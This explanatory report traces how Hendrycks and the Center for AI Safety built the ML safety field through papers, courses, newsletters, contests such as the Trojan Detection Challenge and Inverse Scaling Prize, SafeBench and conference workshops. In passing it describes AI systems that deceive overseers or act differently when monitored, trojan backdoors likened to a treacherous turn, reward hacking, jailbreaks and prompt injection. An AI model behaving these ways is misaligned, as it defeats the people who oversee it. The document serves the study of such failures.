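Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", it kept existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe" instead. Close readers of the appendix could still see what the authors cared about most, because the importance ratings were defined using that phrase. Two dots mean that progress directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes, and three mean that it does so for the more plausible ones.

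They also changed how they introduced some ideas. Safety researchers worry that training may produce a system with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Hendrycks expected an argument from systems theory to persuade more readers, so the paper compares this to how parts of a larger system tend to put their own goals first. The paper also covers systems that deceive their overseers, and illustrates the idea with Volkswagen, which built cars to cheat emissions tests, and with simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever they were monitored.

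The summary for a wider audience, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), was even tamer. It covered robustness, monitoring and alignment with pictures of foggy roads and altered images, and did not mention existential risk.

The forum post gives the reasons that the paper left out. Woodside and Hendrycks explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper presents anomaly detection mostly as a way to warn the operators of dangerous systems and catch malicious users, while the post describes detectors that would watch for rogue AI and might also spot engineered pathogens or a technology that destroys any civilization that invents it. The paper's case for cyberdefense starts from insecure software and power grids, to which the post adds the possibility that a superintelligence would use cyberattacks as one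 of its quickest ways to influence the world. The post also introduces systemic safety as "using AI for furthering longtermist or EA goals", meaning the goals of effective altruists and of people who put great moral weight on the far future.

The post also covers weaknesses more openly. For nearly every problem, it lists criticisms and estimates how far work on that problem would speed up AI in general. The paper does neither for individual problems, so academic readers missed some of the best objections as well as the main motive.

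### Do the problems stand on their own?

Hendrycks explained the motive behind the paper in a public newsletter, and the paper's acknowledgments mention a fellowship from Open Philanthropy. But few machine learning researchers read that newsletter, and a student who saw only the paper's summary could easily have missed the motive. This leaves the paper open to the charge that it recruited people to a cause without telling them what it was.

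An author can reply that a backdoor in a face recognition system is a problem whatever one thinks about human extinction, so a researcher who fixes it has not been tricked. This reply is convincing for backdoors, adversarial attacks and cybersecurity. It helps that the paper mostly leaves out the stakes but keeps the technical reasoning. For instance, it explains how adversarial examples relate to the gaming of a scoring model, and it asks for defenses against large, visible attacks as well as tiny changes to images. A student who followed this advice would be doing roughly what Hendrycks wanted without knowing why he wanted it.

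The reply is much weaker for value clarification. The best reason to build a machine philosopher is that humanity might otherwise lock in bad values for good, and without that reason the project looks like a curiosity. According to the post, nobody was working on it. Many researchers were already working on adversarial robustness, and they hardly needed the existential argument. So leaving out the motive probably kept some researchers from joining the areas that had the fewest. Cybersecurity is an exception because it is both neglected and easy to justify.

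The caution did not last long. By June 2022 Hendrycks was using "x-risk" in the title of a paper for AI researchers, and a year later *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discussed catastrophe at length. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page now lists the 2021 paper next to *Natural Selection Favors AI over Humans*, so readers can quickly find out what Hendrycks, the 2021 paper's first author, thinks.

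### Asking authors about catastrophe

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to state explicitly in their papers how their work bears on existential risk. They still approached the subject gently. They noted that many people think the probability is low, with some estimates in single-digit percentages over the next century, and they took most of their vocabulary from industries that already manage serious hazards.

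One of the borrowed tools is a count of "nines". If *p* is the probability that things go well, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe is 99% each year, the average wait for one is about 100 years. At 99.9%, it is about 1,000 years. Each added nine makes civilization last ten times as long on average, and Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that the returns to better reliability do not diminish steeply. The calculation assumes a constant yearly risk and leaves out the resources needed for each extra nine, which could also rise tenfold.

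The main practical proposal in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" was the X-Risk Sheet, which has fifteen questions. Seven ask for a written answer, such as a scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large loss of life, or a way it might make things worse. The other eight are boxes to tick if a possible weakness applies, such as the method depending on human reliability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on altered images. They again described the benefit as making objectives harder to game. They ticked the box for competitive pressure because the method makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train.

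That answer points to a difficulty with the rule against advancing capabilities, which was also a pillar of Pragmatic AI Safety. Under this version of the rule, a method should improve safety more than it improves general ability (accuracy on ImageNet, say, or scores in Atari games), and a cautious researcher should try to leave general ability almost unchanged. Adversarial training easily meets this standard because it makes models worse at their ordinary task, but that also gives companies a reason not to use it. Companies need no outside pressure to adopt a safety method that improves their product, yet the rule discourages work on such methods.

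Training language models on human preferences is the most important case. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making the model more capable. They recommended modeling lasting values such as friendship and knowledge instead. They also worried that making a model more truthful partly means teaching it more facts, and advised working on honesty and accurate confidence. They were right that preference training has commercial value, since developers use it to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Whether the safety gain was worth the faster progress is still in dispute, and can't be measured with a benchmark in a single paper.

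Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered the objection that safety researchers need to build more capable systems in order to study them. They replied that many problems were already open and that the rest of the field would advance capabilities anyway. Some groups might argue that they should race ahead because their motives are the purest, but Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any group could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that extra money for safety research might do more good.

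A completed sheet can make a weak case for a paper's safety benefit. In the sheet for *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which Hendrycks also worked on, the stated benefit is better institutional decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and in turn slow the use of AI in weapons. Each step is plausible, but the same claim could be made for almost any research that helps governments think, much as the skeptic of these forms had warned. The form's questions about harm are more useful, because researchers rarely volunteer the answers. The Center for AI Safety later encouraged such analyses by offering prizes for them at workshops.

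### What became of the list

Several of the twelve problems are now active research topics, often under other names. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that large research groups scan their models for hazardous abilities that nobody had observed. Leading AI companies and government institutes now routinely test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Work on adversarial robustness has expanded from altered images to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Proxy gaming, usually called reward hacking, is a common concern in training language models, although Woodside and Hendrycks had left it unrated because it did not seem like a separate area. The 2021 paper has only a few sentences on removing a dangerous ability from a trained model, which is now part of a line of research called unlearning.

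Hendrycks and his coauthors did less well on transparency. He said they had deliberately avoided a broad call for interpretability in favor of narrower problems, and in the forum post transparency had the lowest tractability rating and the longest list of criticisms. Interpretability has since become one of the most popular subjects in safety research, while value clarification has attracted much less interest.

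Predicting these problems well doesn't prove that the list influenced how people handled them. Language models reached the general public in late 2022, and companies would have had to deal with jailbreaks and dangerous abilities even if nobody had written a list. The format has lasted, though. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a later talk, Hendrycks still divided the subject into robustness, monitoring and alignment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Hendrycks also co-wrote, lists 16 technical challenges for models whose weights anyone can download.

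## Who was taught by the new courses and textbooks, and what did they learn?

A student who has never trained a neural network can do little with a list of research problems. In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety paid about a hundred students, mostly undergraduates, to learn machine learning and then its safety problems. The center has since moved to shorter courses, and its newer ones are for people who may never have studied machine learning.

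### ML Safety Scholars

The 2022 summer program was called ML Safety Scholars. Woodside, Hendrycks and others announced it under their forum usernames in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022). They planned for students to learn machine learning from MIT's public lectures, then deep learning from courses at Michigan and New York University, and finally safety from lectures by Hendrycks.

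Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied and the Center admitted just over 100. Students who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. Sixty-three graduated and 41 dropped out, most often for personal or health reasons or because they wanted to spend the time on something else. The application form had asked whether they could spare 30 to 40 hours a week, and many had answered yes because they assumed the organizers were exaggerating. Women were much more likely to drop out than men, and made up only 19% of the graduates.

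The organizers suspected 19 students of plagiarism. Woodside, who managed the program, had "naively assumed" that people involved in effective altruism would not cheat. Students who struggled with the assignments cheated more, and Woodside thought that strict deadlines and the stipend contributed. But most graduates said they could not have taken part without the stipend, and Woodside considered it worthwhile despite the cheating.

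Graduates learned more machine learning than safety. The program set aside three weeks for safety, but the deep learning material was so hard that it took up about one of them. Most graduates did well on a final exam, and many said that summarizing research papers had made them less afraid of reading them. In a survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said less important. But the survey left out everyone who had quit, and Woodside later wished the readings had included more skeptical arguments about AI risk.

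Hendrycks had planned to win over people outside the movement, but the summer program mostly trained people who were already interested. The organizers advertised on forums and through groups connected to effective altruism. Ninety percent of the graduates had some prior contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two thirds had read a book on AI safety.

Little is known about what the graduates did next. Woodside planned a follow-up survey for the next spring, but no results seem to be public. Half of the graduates were in their first or second year of university that fall, so any who went straight on to a doctorate would still be early in it today. The Center for AI Safety discontinued the program without waiting for these outcomes. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* modeled the program as poor value compared with student groups and research stipends,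 and named a cheaper course as its successor.

### Introduction to ML Safety

The successor, Introduction to ML Safety, used the lectures Hendrycks had tried out on the summer students. The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* described it as an eight-week course for the fall of 2022, with a $1,000 stipend for people eligible to work in the United States. The course took five hours a week, or about 40 hours in total, compared with roughly 300 for the summer program.

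The Center for AI Safety saved that time by no longer teaching machine learning. According to its *Introduction to ML Safety*, students need a "solid background" in machine learning and deep learning. Anyone without one should first work through six weeks of an MIT course and then 13 lectures from Michigan, or a similar course from New York University.

The course's *Schedule* from early 2023 lists 23 lectures. They cover safety engineering, then the four areas of Hendrycks's 2021 list of problems, then existential risk.

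| Part | Subjects | Programming assignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | Introduction, review of deep learning | Deep learning review |
| Safety engineering | Parts of a risk, models of accidents, rare extreme events | None |
| Robustness | Attacks on models, unfamiliar conditions | Methods for adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Anomalies, uncertainty, transparency, trojans, unexpected behavior | Anomaly detection, trojan detection |
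| Alignment | Honesty, aversion to power, machine ethics | Finding inconsistencies in models trained on ethics |
| Systemic safety | Forecasting, cyberdefense, cooperation | None |
| Existential risk | Arguments for the risk, possible hazards, balancing safety and capabilities, natural selection | None |

Few machine learning students would have learned safety engineering elsewhere. One lecture covers the Swiss cheese model, in which imperfect defenses are layered like slices of cheese with holes in different places. If three defenses fail independently and each stops 90% of failures, one failure in a thousand gets through. The lecture then covers complex systems, where accidents do not follow a simple chain of cause and effect and calculations like this are less reliable.

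Other lectures teach measurements that a student can use in a paper. The one on uncertainty covers the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a model gives and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If a classifier assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its score is 0.25. If it had assigned 70% confidence to the same answers, its score would have been 0.21. It would have got no more answers right, but people would know better when to rely on it.

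The course was more candid about its motive than the 2021 paper had been. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) said that most existing material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk, which a course for machine learning researchers could not assume. Hendrycks therefore left most of the discussion of this risk to the end, but students who finished the course would still have heard the argument. The final assignment encouraged them to judge the arguments for themselves.

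The Center for AI Safety ran two online cohorts in 2023. Its *AISN #28* (2023) reported a total of about 100 "students, researchers, and industry engineers", roughly as many as the Center had admitted in the summer of 2022. It did not report how many finished or what they did afterwards.

### A safety engineer's objections

One of the course's first participants, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, published a detailed critique, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer had professional experience in safety but not in machine learning, and had watched the videos and looked through the review questions. Woodside, who had helped make the course, added replies.

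The engineer liked the systematic approach but often could not see how a lecture related to the risks the course was supposed to reduce. For instance, many of the robustness methods were specific to image classifiers, and it was unclear how they would carry over to much more powerful systems. Woodside agreed but thought the methods could still give some insight into what general robustness requires. The engineer also could not see why better forecasting or cyberdefense belonged in a course on ML safety. Woodside answered that a responsible developer's model could be stolen and used irresponsibly.

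Some of the complaints probably reflect the engineer's background more than the course. The engineer thought that making classifiers harder to fool was much the same as making them more capable, but Woodside pointed out that it usually lowers accuracy. The engineer also suspected that better-calibrated confidence mainly makes a model more powerful, but the Brier score example shows that this is not necessarily true.

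The engineer had a stronger case about safety engineering. The lecture on accidents introduced STAMP, a framework for analyzing accidents in complex systems, but the rest of the course never applied it. The engineer also found the section on existential risk thin because it gave famous people's opinions instead of explaining in detail how today's systems might lead to a catastrophe. Woodside replied that this section was unfinished.

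A commenter defended the thin treatment, arguing that a fuller one might put off people who had come only for the technical content. Hendrycks had given much the same reason for the 2021 paper's caution. The engineer replied that dropping the section would be better than quoting famous people without properly engaging with the arguments. The Center evidently chose to expand the section, which by early 2023 had lectures on specific hazards and on natural selection among AI systems.

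### A newsletter for researchers

A working researcher is unlikely to take an eight-week introductory course, but might read a newsletter. The ML Safety Newsletter summarizes recent technical papers and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *MLSN #8*, was meant to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". One item in that issue explained an attempt to find the parts of a small language model that identify whom a sentence refers to. The next issue, *MLSN #9*, covered a way to make language models harder to fool and a proposal for monitoring large training runs. It also featured the Center's own work, including a benchmark of how far AI agents sacrifice ethics for reward.

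It is hard to tell how many researchers the newsletter reaches. At the end of 2023 the Center counted more than 7,500 subscribers to its two newsletters, one of which, the AI Safety Newsletter, is for general readers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), the general newsletter's readership tripled during 2024 to more than 24,000, which implies about 8,000 readers at the start of the year. It therefore probably accounted for most of the 2023 total.

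The technical newsletter has also appeared irregularly. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* called it monthly, but number 9 came out in spring 2023 and number 14 not until 2025. The center's general newsletter, the *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), now comes out about every two weeks and reached number 86 in November.

### A textbook for people outside machine learning

The Center's teaching also moved toward general readers. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) draws on economics, safety engineering and the study of complex systems as well as machine learning. Taylor & Francis published it, and anyone can read it free online. It covers some of the same technical problems as the earlier course, such as adversarial attacks and proxy gaming, but gives much more space to competition between AI developers, malicious use and international governance.

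The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, based on the book, is free and assumes no technical knowledge. Participants spend about five hours a week on it, with eight weeks of readings and small-group discussions and four weeks on their own project, which can be a short report or a critique of a claim about AI safety. The first round, in 2024, had 240 participants, more than twice as many as the technical course had in all of 2023.

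Some participants are technical, and the Center quotes a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon who valued the project. But the Center also recruits well outside the field. Edson (2025), *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, used a professional association's mailing list to invite political scientists to join the winter cohort. Recruiting them makes sense if the important decisions about AI are partly political, but it does little to produce the thousands of machine learning researchers Hendrycks wanted in 2021.

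The Center for AI Safety now also offers Introduction to AI Safety, a free Coursera course that shortens and updates the textbook. The Center's *Work overview* features this course and the longer textbook course, but not Introduction to ML Safety. Its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* describes the textbook course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". That is a plausible number of participants, but the Center has published no evidence on how many of them went on to work in AI safety or became leaders in it.

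### Did universities take the subject up?

Woodside and his colleagues had hoped professors would teach Introduction to ML Safety at their own universities, and in August 2022 Woodside said some universities would host a version that fall. A university can host a class without making it part of a degree. A course belongs to a department when the department gives credit for it and its own teachers decide its content.

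Much of the teaching on campuses does not meet that standard. At Groningen, a student group took more than 40 people through another introductory program over two years before switching to the Center's new course. AISIG's *Courses* announced the switch for the 2024–2025 academic year. At MIT, a student group runs an eight-week reading group with no work outside the weekly meetings, according to MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Such groups can start without waiting for a curriculum committee, but they depend on students who soon graduate.

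Other nonprofits also supply material to universities. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) offers an open textbook and certificates for people who complete a course, and it lists courses at the École normale supérieure in Paris and the University of British Columbia. These certificates are not university credit, though a university can give credit for a course that uses a nonprofit's book.

Harvard's computer science department offered a course on AI alignment and safety in the fall of 2025, taught by Boaz Barak, a professor of theoretical computer science who has also worked on safety at OpenAI. According to Harvard's course evaluation (2025), it had 65 students, about two thirds as many as the Center's technical course had in all of 2023. The 35 who gave an overall rating gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department mean of 3.99. The high rating is not very surprising,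 because these students had chosen an optional advanced course. Harvard listed the course under "Topics in Foundations of ML", a heading that lets a professor try a subject without committing the department to offer it every year.

Stanford had offered an introductory course, CS120, a year earlier. Max Lamparth, then a postdoctoral fellow, taught it, so it too depended on the interest of one person, who had no permanent post. Universities may teach the subject under many other titles, so these two courses are weak evidence of how common such teaching is.

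Both courses differed from the Center's. Barak drew up his own syllabus, and Stanford (2024) based its course mainly on technical research papers. Stanford's course reached human preferences in the second week, while Hendrycks, who regarded much preference training as capabilities work, had given the topic no lecture of its own. The Center also had no obvious book to offer these departments, because Hendrycks had written the textbook for readers without technical training and had left the technical course as lectures, notes and assignments.

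## How did competitions and prizes draw researchers to safety problems?

A researcher can enter a competition without taking a course, changing supervisor or caring about existential risk. The organizers choose the dataset, scoring method and deadline, the parts of a project that a newcomer would struggle with most. Machine learning researchers already know the format, and a competition at a major conference can also give the winners a publication.

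Prizes suit funders who cannot predict who will solve a problem. They pay only for results, so entrants bear the cost of failed attempts. Prizes work best when entries are easy to check. A computer can score a detector quickly, but judges may argue at length over whether an idea is important. Five of the contests that safety researchers announced in 2022 offered up to about $1.5 million in total, but most of that money apparently never went to entrants.

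### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran the most smoothly of the contests. It was an official NeurIPS 2022 competition, and the Center for AI Safety lists it among its projects. Existing detectors scored above 90 out of 100 on many standard trojans, and US government researchers had run a trojan competition since 2019. But recent theoretical work had shown that in simple cases an attacker can make a trojan practically undetectable. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) therefore examined how hard it is to find hidden behavior designed to evade detection.

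The competition's website also explained why this might matter for advanced AI and called trojans the closest modern analogue of a treacherous turn. The academic paper on the results leaves this out and presents the subject as a security problem.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition whose organizers trained about 8,000 small image classifiers, totaling more than 60 gigabytes, for the dataset. In the primary round, entrants could detect trojans, work out which label a known trojan produces, locate its trigger in the image, or build trojans that would get past existing detectors. In the final round, they tried to detect trojans made with a method from one of the teams that had done best at evading detection. The organizers did not let entrants train extra networks for the detection and analysis tasks, because that would have favored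 teams with a lot of computing power. They also offered $100 in computing credits to student teams that could not otherwise take part.

Open Philanthropy paid for the $50,000 in prizes. Of the 193 teams that joined, only 70 submitted anything, and they made 1,210 submissions in total, an average of 17 each. The prize money came to about $700 per team that submitted.

| Task | What the score measures | Best score from the organizers' baselines | Winning score |
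| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect trojans | Pairs of one trojaned and one clean network ranked correctly (guessing gives 50) | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Predict the trojan's label | Percentage correct | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true location (perfect is 100) | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Build evasive trojans | Highest score of any baseline detector (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Detect an entrant's trojans (final round) | Pairs ranked correctly | 60.3 | 100 |

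The final round gave the clearest evidence that a trojan may fool existing detectors yet still be easy to catch with a new one. Two of the three existing detectors did no better than guessing, but the best entrants separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. The team that won the main detection track used little more than simple statistics about each layer's parameters.

These results are less reassuring outside the competition. Entrants in the main detection track could train on about a thousand networks labeled as trojaned or clean. Someone checking a downloaded model would rarely have such a set, and someone worried about a treacherous turn would have no confirmed examples. Most winners also used different methods for different kinds of network, and nobody could locate triggers reliably.

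The scoring of the evasion track also had a flaw. Entrants could improve their result by pushing certain detectors' scores below 50, even though a detector that is reliably wrong is useful, because one can reverse its answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning trojans beat their own even after they accounted for this. The flaw was a mild case of proxy gaming, one of the problems on Hendrycks's 2021 list.

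The winners became co-authors of the results paper. Some already knew the subject well, including a team from Purdue and Rutgers that combined two published detectors researchers at those universities had helped develop. But the winners of the main detection track came from Exness, an online trading company, so the contest reached beyond the usual academic groups. It is unclear how many newcomers kept working on trojans. Pavel Pleskov, one of the winners, also co-wrote a companion paper with the organizers, but that paper describes the trojans they used in the contest, so the collaboration may have started earlier.

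The 2023 edition moved from image classifiers to language models and added a track on automated "red teaming", or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. The 2022 networks do not seem to have become a lasting benchmark, but some of the organizers kept working on competitions. Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others wrote a NeurIPS 2025 paper on a large public competition about the security of AI agents.

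### Paying people to find failures

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize supplied the datasets. A team from New York University offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Models usually improve with size, so the team suspected that exceptions would show where training actively teaches bad behavior. The organizers also recruited on a linguistics mailing list, inviting philosophers and cognitive scientists as well as linguists and promising tools that a beginner could use.

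One winning task asked a model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead. Each entry needed at least 300 examples and an argument for why the failure mattered. The organizers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one public model.

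*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest attracted 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won any of the five $20,000 second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would have serious consequences in practice.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) then showed that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell and then rose again in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, all eleven trends became U-shaped or flat. McKenzie and colleagues replied that on three of the tasks described as U-shaped, the larger models had improved but were still worse than small ones. They also reported the opposite pattern for prompt injection, in which a text the model is supposed to process contains instructions of its own. As models grew,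 they first got better at resisting it and then got worse. That may be the contest's most useful finding, since prompt injection is now a practical problem for AI agents that read web pages and email.

The winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize soon became less useful as tests. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 100% on one that its predecessors had failed. A reader of the prize results pointed out that OpenAI might have trained the model to avoid such mistakes, and suggested that future contests keep half of the tasks secret. Academic interest in the finding lasted longer, and *Inverse Scaling* was presented as a poster at ICLR in 2025.

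There is some evidence that entrants continued this research after the contest. The two researchers who won with a task on negation followed it with a more detailed paper in 2023. Another winner, Tomasz Korbak, published with two of the organizers a few months after the contest closed, but they had probably started that work before the organizers chose the winners.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had quickly become a large funder of work on AI risk and had promised money for several of the contests.

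| Contest | Prizes announced in 2022 | Source of the money | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy | Completed |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | Future Fund at first, later Open Philanthropy | Eleven prizes of $5,000 |
| Autocast | $625,000 | Unclear | Delayed, with no known winners |
| Moral uncertainty | $100,000 | Unclear | No known results |
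| Benchmark ideas | $100,000 to $500,000 | Future Fund | Cancelled |

The two contests with known winners account for about $105,000 in prizes, or 7% of the maximum on offer. FTX's collapse was only part of the reason for the shortfall. The Inverse Scaling Prize would have left most of its prize money unawarded anyway, and its organizers had also given nothing above a third prize in the first round, which they judged before the collapse. Open Philanthropy funded the prizes instead, through a $49,500 grant to FAR AI, which handled the payments. The grant was slightly less than the cost of eleven third prizes, perhaps because some winners were not eligible for money.

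The Future Fund had also announced its own essay prizes, worth up to $1.5 million each, for work that tested its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who had just left, told entrants that the fund was very unlikely to pay and suggested they submit to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. That contest later awarded a total of $225,000 to six entries.

Autocast was the largest of the five. Teams had to build models that forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile before a given date. The warm-up round, with $100,000 of the prize money, opened in September 2022 and, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, was due to end in February 2023.

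On the last day of 2022, an entrant asked on the contest's forum whether any of the money came from FTX (hrosspet, 2022, *Source of funding*). The question was sensible because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes demand back money it gave away. According to the contest's website, the Center for AI Safety was paying at the time. Someone replied on the forum that the organizers were still waiting for Open Philanthropy to decide on funding, which suggests that they did not have all of the money. The same entrant complained in *Competition deadline changed?* that the deadline had moved to June without an announcement on the forum, and another entrant said they had already emailed the organizers about it. It is unclear whether anyone received a prize.

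Other organizers have continued to run forecasting contests. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, started a $120,000 series for AI systems in 2024, and a successor to that series was still running in late 2025. These contests use questions about events that have not happened yet. A fixed collection of past questions like Autocast's becomes less useful over time, because newer models may have read the answers during training. The later contests are evidence of interest in the subject, but not evidence that Autocast created that interest.

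The moral uncertainty prize was for models that could detect when a situation is morally ambiguous, so that they could proceed cautiously or ask a person to step in. The first round was open until May 2023, but the organizers do not seem to have published any results. This task would have been harder to score than trojan detection, because people disagree about which cases are ambiguous.

### From benchmark ideas to SafeBench

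The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning proposal. Entrants had to submit only a short write-up of a benchmark that would encourage research on reducing existential risk, and did not have to build it. Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns judged the entries. One reader liked the size of the prizes because earlier, smaller ones had attracted little work from outside the effective altruism community.

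Nobody learned whether this would have worked, because the benchmark contest lost its funding. It depended on a Future Fund program that let selected people distribute the fund's money, and Oliver Z, who worked at the Center, later confirmed that the contest had lost its funding because of FTX. The trojan challenge attracted 70 active teams with a total prize fund no bigger than the benchmark contest's smallest prize, which suggests that large sums are not essential.

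The Center tried again in March 2024 with SafeBench. Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* named Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, as the new funder and set a February 2025 deadline. SafeBench was in practice the successor to the cancelled contest, since it had the same four categories and Hendrycks was again a judge. But its budget was half the earlier contest's maximum, and its prizes went to benchmarks that people had already built.

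According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, SafeBench attracted nearly 100 submissions. Three won $50,000 each:

- Cybench, which tests whether language models can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises.
- AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents resist prompt injection while carrying out ordinary tasks.
- BackdoorLLM, which compares backdoor attacks on language models.

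Five others won $20,000 each. They cover attacks on real web applications, jailbreaks that use images, models that behave well only when someone might catch them, models' knowledge of their own situation, and errors in biology lab procedures.

SafeBench probably did more to reward researchers than to recruit them. Invariant Labs, which built AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, presented it at NeurIPS 2024 before the contest closed. Cybench came from a Stanford group whose advisers included the computer science professors Percy Liang and Dan Boneh, according to Stanford Law School. Researchers like these had good academic reasons to build a benchmark even without a prize. The money may have had more effect on BioLP-bench, a single-author test of lab procedures.

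Several winners also differ from the ImageNet-style benchmarks that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted, on which a higher score would mean safer AI. A higher score on Cybench means a model is better at hacking. Developers and governments can use that score as a warning, but a student who raises it makes the problem worse. AgentDojo is closer to the original idea because researchers can use it to compare defenses.

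By the time SafeBench announced its winners in April 2025, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench, a benchmark of hacking ability, to test leading models. Anthropic was still running it in early 2026, but its newest model solved nearly every task, so the benchmark could no longer measure how much later models improved.

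## How did safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR develop from 2019 onward?

Workshops suited the parts of ML safety that had no benchmark yet, because they take papers on anything within their topic, including unfinished work, while a competition only works for problems that someone can score.

Safety researchers had organized a few workshops before 2019. Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the 2021 list of problems, helped run one on reliable machine learning at ICML in 2016 with two people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The next year, Steinhardt and David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montreal, helped organize a NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI. From 2019 there were many more workshops, and people with no obvious connection to the campaigns ran a good share of them.

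### How workshops get a slot and choose papers

Researchers serve as the workshop chairs who choose among proposals at the three main conferences. NeurIPS's *Organizers* (2019) lists Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind as that year's chairs. Reviewers judge the team as well as the topic, so a campaign can improve its chances by recruiting well-known organizers. An accepted workshop is therefore decent evidence that respected people will publicly support a subject, but weaker evidence that many others want to work on it.

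ICLR first hosted workshops on particular topics in 2019, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019). Before that, it had a single track for all workshop papers, so the first safety workshop at ICLR that year does not show that interest had suddenly grown.

Workshop organizers set their own rules for papers once they have a slot. The ICLR workshop, SafeML, first asked for four-page papers with the authors' names on them, according to ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019). The organizers later made submissions anonymous, allowed up to eight pages and extended the deadline to March 1, which left three weeks for reviewing. ICLR (2019) lists more than 40 reviewers, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment, and Solon Barocas, a leading researcher on fairness.

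Another 2019 workshop, NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, planned a much faster review, with submissions due on September 22 and decisions promised by September 30. Authors submitted by email, and their papers were not anonymous. By comparison, the main track of NeurIPS 2026 took about 20 weeks to reach decisions. Eight days is enough time to reject papers that are off topic or plainly wrong, but not to check a proof or rerun an experiment.

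SafeML even let authors submit the same paper elsewhere at the same time, so they gave up very little by taking part. This makes a workshop an easy way to attract people from neighboring topics, but it also makes the number of papers a poor measure of how committed their authors are to the subject.

The table lists workshops from 2019 to 2024 that covered safety broadly or shared organizers with one that did.

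| Workshop | Conference | Organizers' affiliations | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Machine Learning (SafeML) | ICLR, May 2019 | DeepMind, Cambridge, Oxford, ETH Zurich | Specification, robustness and assurance |
| Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | ICML, June 2019 | Stanford, Berkeley and others | Attacks on models, misuse, privacy |
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | ICML, June 2019 | Berkeley, Google and others | Unfamiliar inputs, accurate confidence |
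| Safety and Robustness in Decision-making | NeurIPS, December 2019 | Google, Facebook, Technion, New Hampshire, Caltech | Safe decisions under noise and uncertainty |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | ICLR, May 2021 | Berkeley, Maryland, Illinois and others | Attacks and defenses, safety constraints |
| ML Safety Workshop | NeurIPS, December 2022 | Center for AI Safety, Berkeley, DeepMind, Google | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety |
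| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) | NeurIPS, December 2023 and December 2024 | Cambridge, New York University and others | Harms of language models, from bias to misalignment |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML, July 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere, Stanford | Risks from agents and other newer systems |
| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS, December 2024 | Mila (Montreal), National University of Singapore and others | Risks of generative models |

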